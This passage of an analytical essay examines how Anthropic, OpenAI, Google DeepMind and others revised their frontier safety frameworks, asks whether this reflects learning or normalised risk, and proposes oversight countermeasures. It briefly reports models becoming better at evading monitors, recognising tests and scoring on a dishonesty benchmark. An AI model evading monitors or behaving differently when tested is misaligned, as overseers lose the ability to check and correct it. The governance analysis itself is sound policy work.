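| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrows the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security has to stop | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with rivals' models | OpenAI's rival clause in April; GPT-5 in August |
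| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Removes the pledge to pause whatever rivals do | GPT-5.3-Codex earlier in the month |
| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Four smaller revisions | Mythos Preview in April; Fable 5 launched and suspended in June |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Strengthens ten commitments and weakens six | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview ten days earlier |

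Zhu's record ends in July 2026, but OpenAI was still using its 2025 version in October.

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in stages. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the original pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.0 let the chief executive and another officer approve interim measures instead. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it promised to pause training if its security was not ready. Under the narrower promise in Version 3.0, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but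 only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

OpenAI announced its clause about rivals in a change log, but it didn't announce that the same revision dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" and left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had applied when a model made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". Version 3.0 removed that figure and compares progress with unspecified "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues point out that the same revision replaced three named review councils with an "appropriate governance function".

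Zhu traced 12 revisions by seven developers and found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The figure is weaker evidence of drift than it appears because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers that share to slightly under half. The count also gives equal weight to deleting a pledge to pause and changing reviews from six-monthly to yearly. In the five traced revisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 156 commitments were weakened, 33 were strengthened and 77 were added.

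Claude models helped Zhu classify the changes, including those to Anthropic's own policy, and no other person classified them independently. Two other Claude models classified a sample and also found mostly weakening. Commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weakened, but excluding them lowers the share only to 70%. The direction of change therefore seems fairly reliable, but the reasons for it remain unestablished.

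### Learning or competition

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell healthy revision from normalisation. Companies' revisions would follow new information about safety if they are learning, but competitive events if they are normalising risk. With normalisation, the language would also become more permissive and provisions about competitors more entrenched.

The wording fits the second pattern quite well. OpenAI's Beta framework had no provision for a rival with weaker safeguards, but version 2 does, and Google DeepMind added its own five months later. Anthropic already had one in version 2.2, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. That appendix can also raise standards, because in it Anthropic promises to follow stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

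The timing is much weaker evidence, because major model launches are so frequent. If rivals launch 12 notable models a year at random dates, any given revision has about a 63% chance of coming within 30 days after a launch. With 24 launches a year, the chance is 86%, and there is almost an even chance that five revisions in a row will all come that soon after a launch. A proper test would need a list of competitive and safety events that someone drew up before looking at the revisions.

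Some events also belong on both lists. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was both a competitor's new model and important evidence about what AI could do to computer security. Google DeepMind's revision ten days later was the only one of the five traced that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. It could be a response to that evidence, though the company had probably drafted much of the revision beforehand.

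Anthropic has explained its reasons in the most detail. In February, it said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the protections planned for later levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its own highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

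The other reason is competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Ambiguous tests are a good reason to stop relying on fixed levels, but they don't justify dropping the pause, because uncertainty about a model's danger could equally justify more caution. Anthropic had responded to earlier ambiguous results by adding protections. The case for dropping the pause depends instead on competition and on how little one company can do alone.

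That case may be right, but it rests on a forecast about competitors that a company has an incentive to believe. Anthropic also lowered its standard deliberately and explained why, whereas nobody at NASA lowered the standard for seals in a single open decision. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, Anthropic's change would count as normalisation because the motive was competitive, although Vaughan's theory concerns changes that people barely notice making.

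Google DeepMind gave a much less detailed explanation. It announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, although the change removed a number. OpenAI's clause, much like Anthropic's, reflects a concern about less careful rivals.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Revised policies and the departures of safety researchers are consistent with normalisation, but also with "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They point out that a full record of normalisation usually becomes available only after a disaster. Zhu's study systematically compares policy versions, as they called for, but doesn't match the revisions against competitive and safety events.

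### Pauses and withheld models

Pauses in testing and training in 2026 suggest that release had not become automatic. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests in July, and OpenAI paused training in August and again in September.

These pauses are weaker evidence against normalisation than they seem, because they followed incidents, and Vaughan's theory is about what organisations do while nothing has visibly gone wrong. A long pause after an accident also does not prevent the same process from starting again. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after losing *Challenger*, but in 2003 it lost *Columbia* after again getting used to a recurring fault, this time foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle during launch.

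Better evidence comes from decisions to hold back a model before it has harmed anyone. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its test results, three months before the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, which is the opposite of how NASA treated its engineers' doubts. OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over less than catastrophic faults. These cases refute the strong claim that tests can no longer affect a release.

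Even so, an organisation can be careful about most dangers while it gets used to one of them. NASA often postponed launches, and it had delayed *Challenger*'s last flight several times because of bad weather and a faulty hatch. To find out whether a company is getting used to a danger, outsiders should follow a single fault through several releases instead of counting how often the company stops a release.

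OpenAI's Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI released both models, giving reasons and adding protections each time. Two releases are too few to establish a pattern, but the company has not published a level of evasion that would stop a launch. The comparison with the seals will be much stronger if OpenAI accepts this fault again in a later model that is even harder to monitor, and it will fail if OpenAI publishes a limit and holds back a model that exceeds it.

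A framework's text can also make release the normal outcome, without any drift. Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's 2025 framework encourages the deployment of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. Encouraging deployment is reasonable if the "High" threshold is set correctly and the tests can detect when a model crosses it. If either assumption is wrong, a developer could follow the framework exactly and still release a model it should have withheld.

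### Legitimacy without a limit

Testing can also win a company trust it hasn't earned, even if its standards never change. A system card full of test results looks like an inspection certificate, and readers may trust the model more because of it. That trust is unearned if no result would have stopped the launch.

Ziosi and colleagues raise a version of this concern about safety cases, which can't rule out unknown risks and may therefore create a false sense of safety. They also report that developers apply capability thresholds in different ways and often leave out safety margins. This makes it hard for outsiders to understand why a company released a model, even when they can see the results.

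But published tests create a record that other people can use. A company that published nothing would be harder to criticise without being any safer. Zhu could measure how far companies had weakened their commitments only because the companies had published them. Readers could compare OpenAI's honeypot result with AISI's findings on Astra because both organisations had released them.

This is a good reply as long as the record stays complete. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its summary of what changed. Meta's framework originally covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. Meta later replaced the file without changing its version number, and the new text covers only models that exceed them. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an account of the changes.

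Even when a company publishes an account, it may leave out a lot. Zhu found that 64% of significant changes were "silent", meaning that a reader of the company's account would not learn that a particular commitment had changed or in which direction. Changes that weakened commitments were silent more often than changes that strengthened them, at 70% against 52%. Zhu argues that a tendency to advertise improvements would produce this difference, but ordinary loss of information inside a company would not. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, however, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention most changes in some form, but to be vaguer about those that weaken a commitment.

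The law doesn't yet require developers to disclose much about changes to their commitments. California requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a change log. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every changed commitment and say whether it has become stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. For version 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five significant changes, while the company's two written summaries missed or obscured two of them. A marked-up copy takes almost no effort to produce, so there is little reason not to require one.

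Developers could deal with most of the problem of false legitimacy just as easily by stating, next to each result in a system card, what limit applied to it or that there was none. Readers could then tell which results show that a model passed a test and which are only measurements.

### Countermeasures

Barkett and colleagues warn that adding rules is unlikely to be enough, because organisations drift while following their rules. The countermeasures below must therefore change who has to act and what happens if they don't.

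A company that sets a limit before testing can still change it later. xAI once required that its models be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. This was a very lax limit, but outsiders could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general process for judging whether risks are acceptable.

A simple protection would be to apply stricter criteria immediately but looser ones only to models whose testing has not yet begun. OpenAI published its 2025 framework the day before it released o3, the first model it launched under the new version. This rule would have required it to judge o3 by the old version. The rule would sometimes keep a bad criterion in force for a few extra months, but that seems a minor drawback. Anthropic's objection that tests are too ambiguous for fixed levels is stronger, but a company can answer it by deciding in advance how to handle ambiguous results.

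Making stopping the default applies the stricter burden of proof at every stage, which directly counters the reversal that happened at NASA. Barkett and colleagues argue that a staged release gives little protection if each stage follows automatically unless somebody objects. The weakness of this default is that people under pressure may accept weak evidence.

A company's approval record won't reveal whether testing has made release the default. If reviewers have approved 30 models out of 30, either all the models were good or the reviewers approve everything. To find out, a board committee could occasionally send reviewers a realistic file in which one result clearly breaks a limit, and see whether they stop the launch. This would take a few days of work. Reviewers might learn to recognise the exercise, as some models already recognise when they are being tested.

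Requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing takes little effort and helps information reach the people who decide. It would probably not have saved *Challenger* on its own, because the managers had heard the engineers' objections the night before the launch and overruled them. The main benefit is that a named person has to give reasons, which others can check later. The rule would work better if objections also went to somebody outside the company.

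Staff must feel safe enough to object. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its protection of people who speak up, which included anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation, and gave OpenAI 25%. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying aviation's anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents. This would be particularly useful for small faults that nobody would risk their job to report, such as the workarounds at Three Mile Island.

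**An independent power to halt** is the strongest of the four, because the other three leave the decision with people who want to launch. It is also the hardest to arrange. The Federal Aviation Administration had the legal power to refuse the 737 MAX but relied on Boeing's employees for much of its information. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Barkett and colleagues offer as a model, investigates independently and publishes its findings but can't ground an aircraft. An effective body would need both the authority to halt a release and its own means of gathering information.

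OpenAI already has part of this. Its framework lets the board reverse a release decision, and a board committee can demand reports from the company's leaders. But Coggins and colleagues find that the framework contains only a request, not a requirement, that the committee hold the chief executive accountable for bypassing risk evaluations. Release also remains the default if the committee has to intervene to stop a launch. OpenAI could strengthen the committee by giving it its own technical staff and requiring its signature before releasing any model at the High or Critical level.
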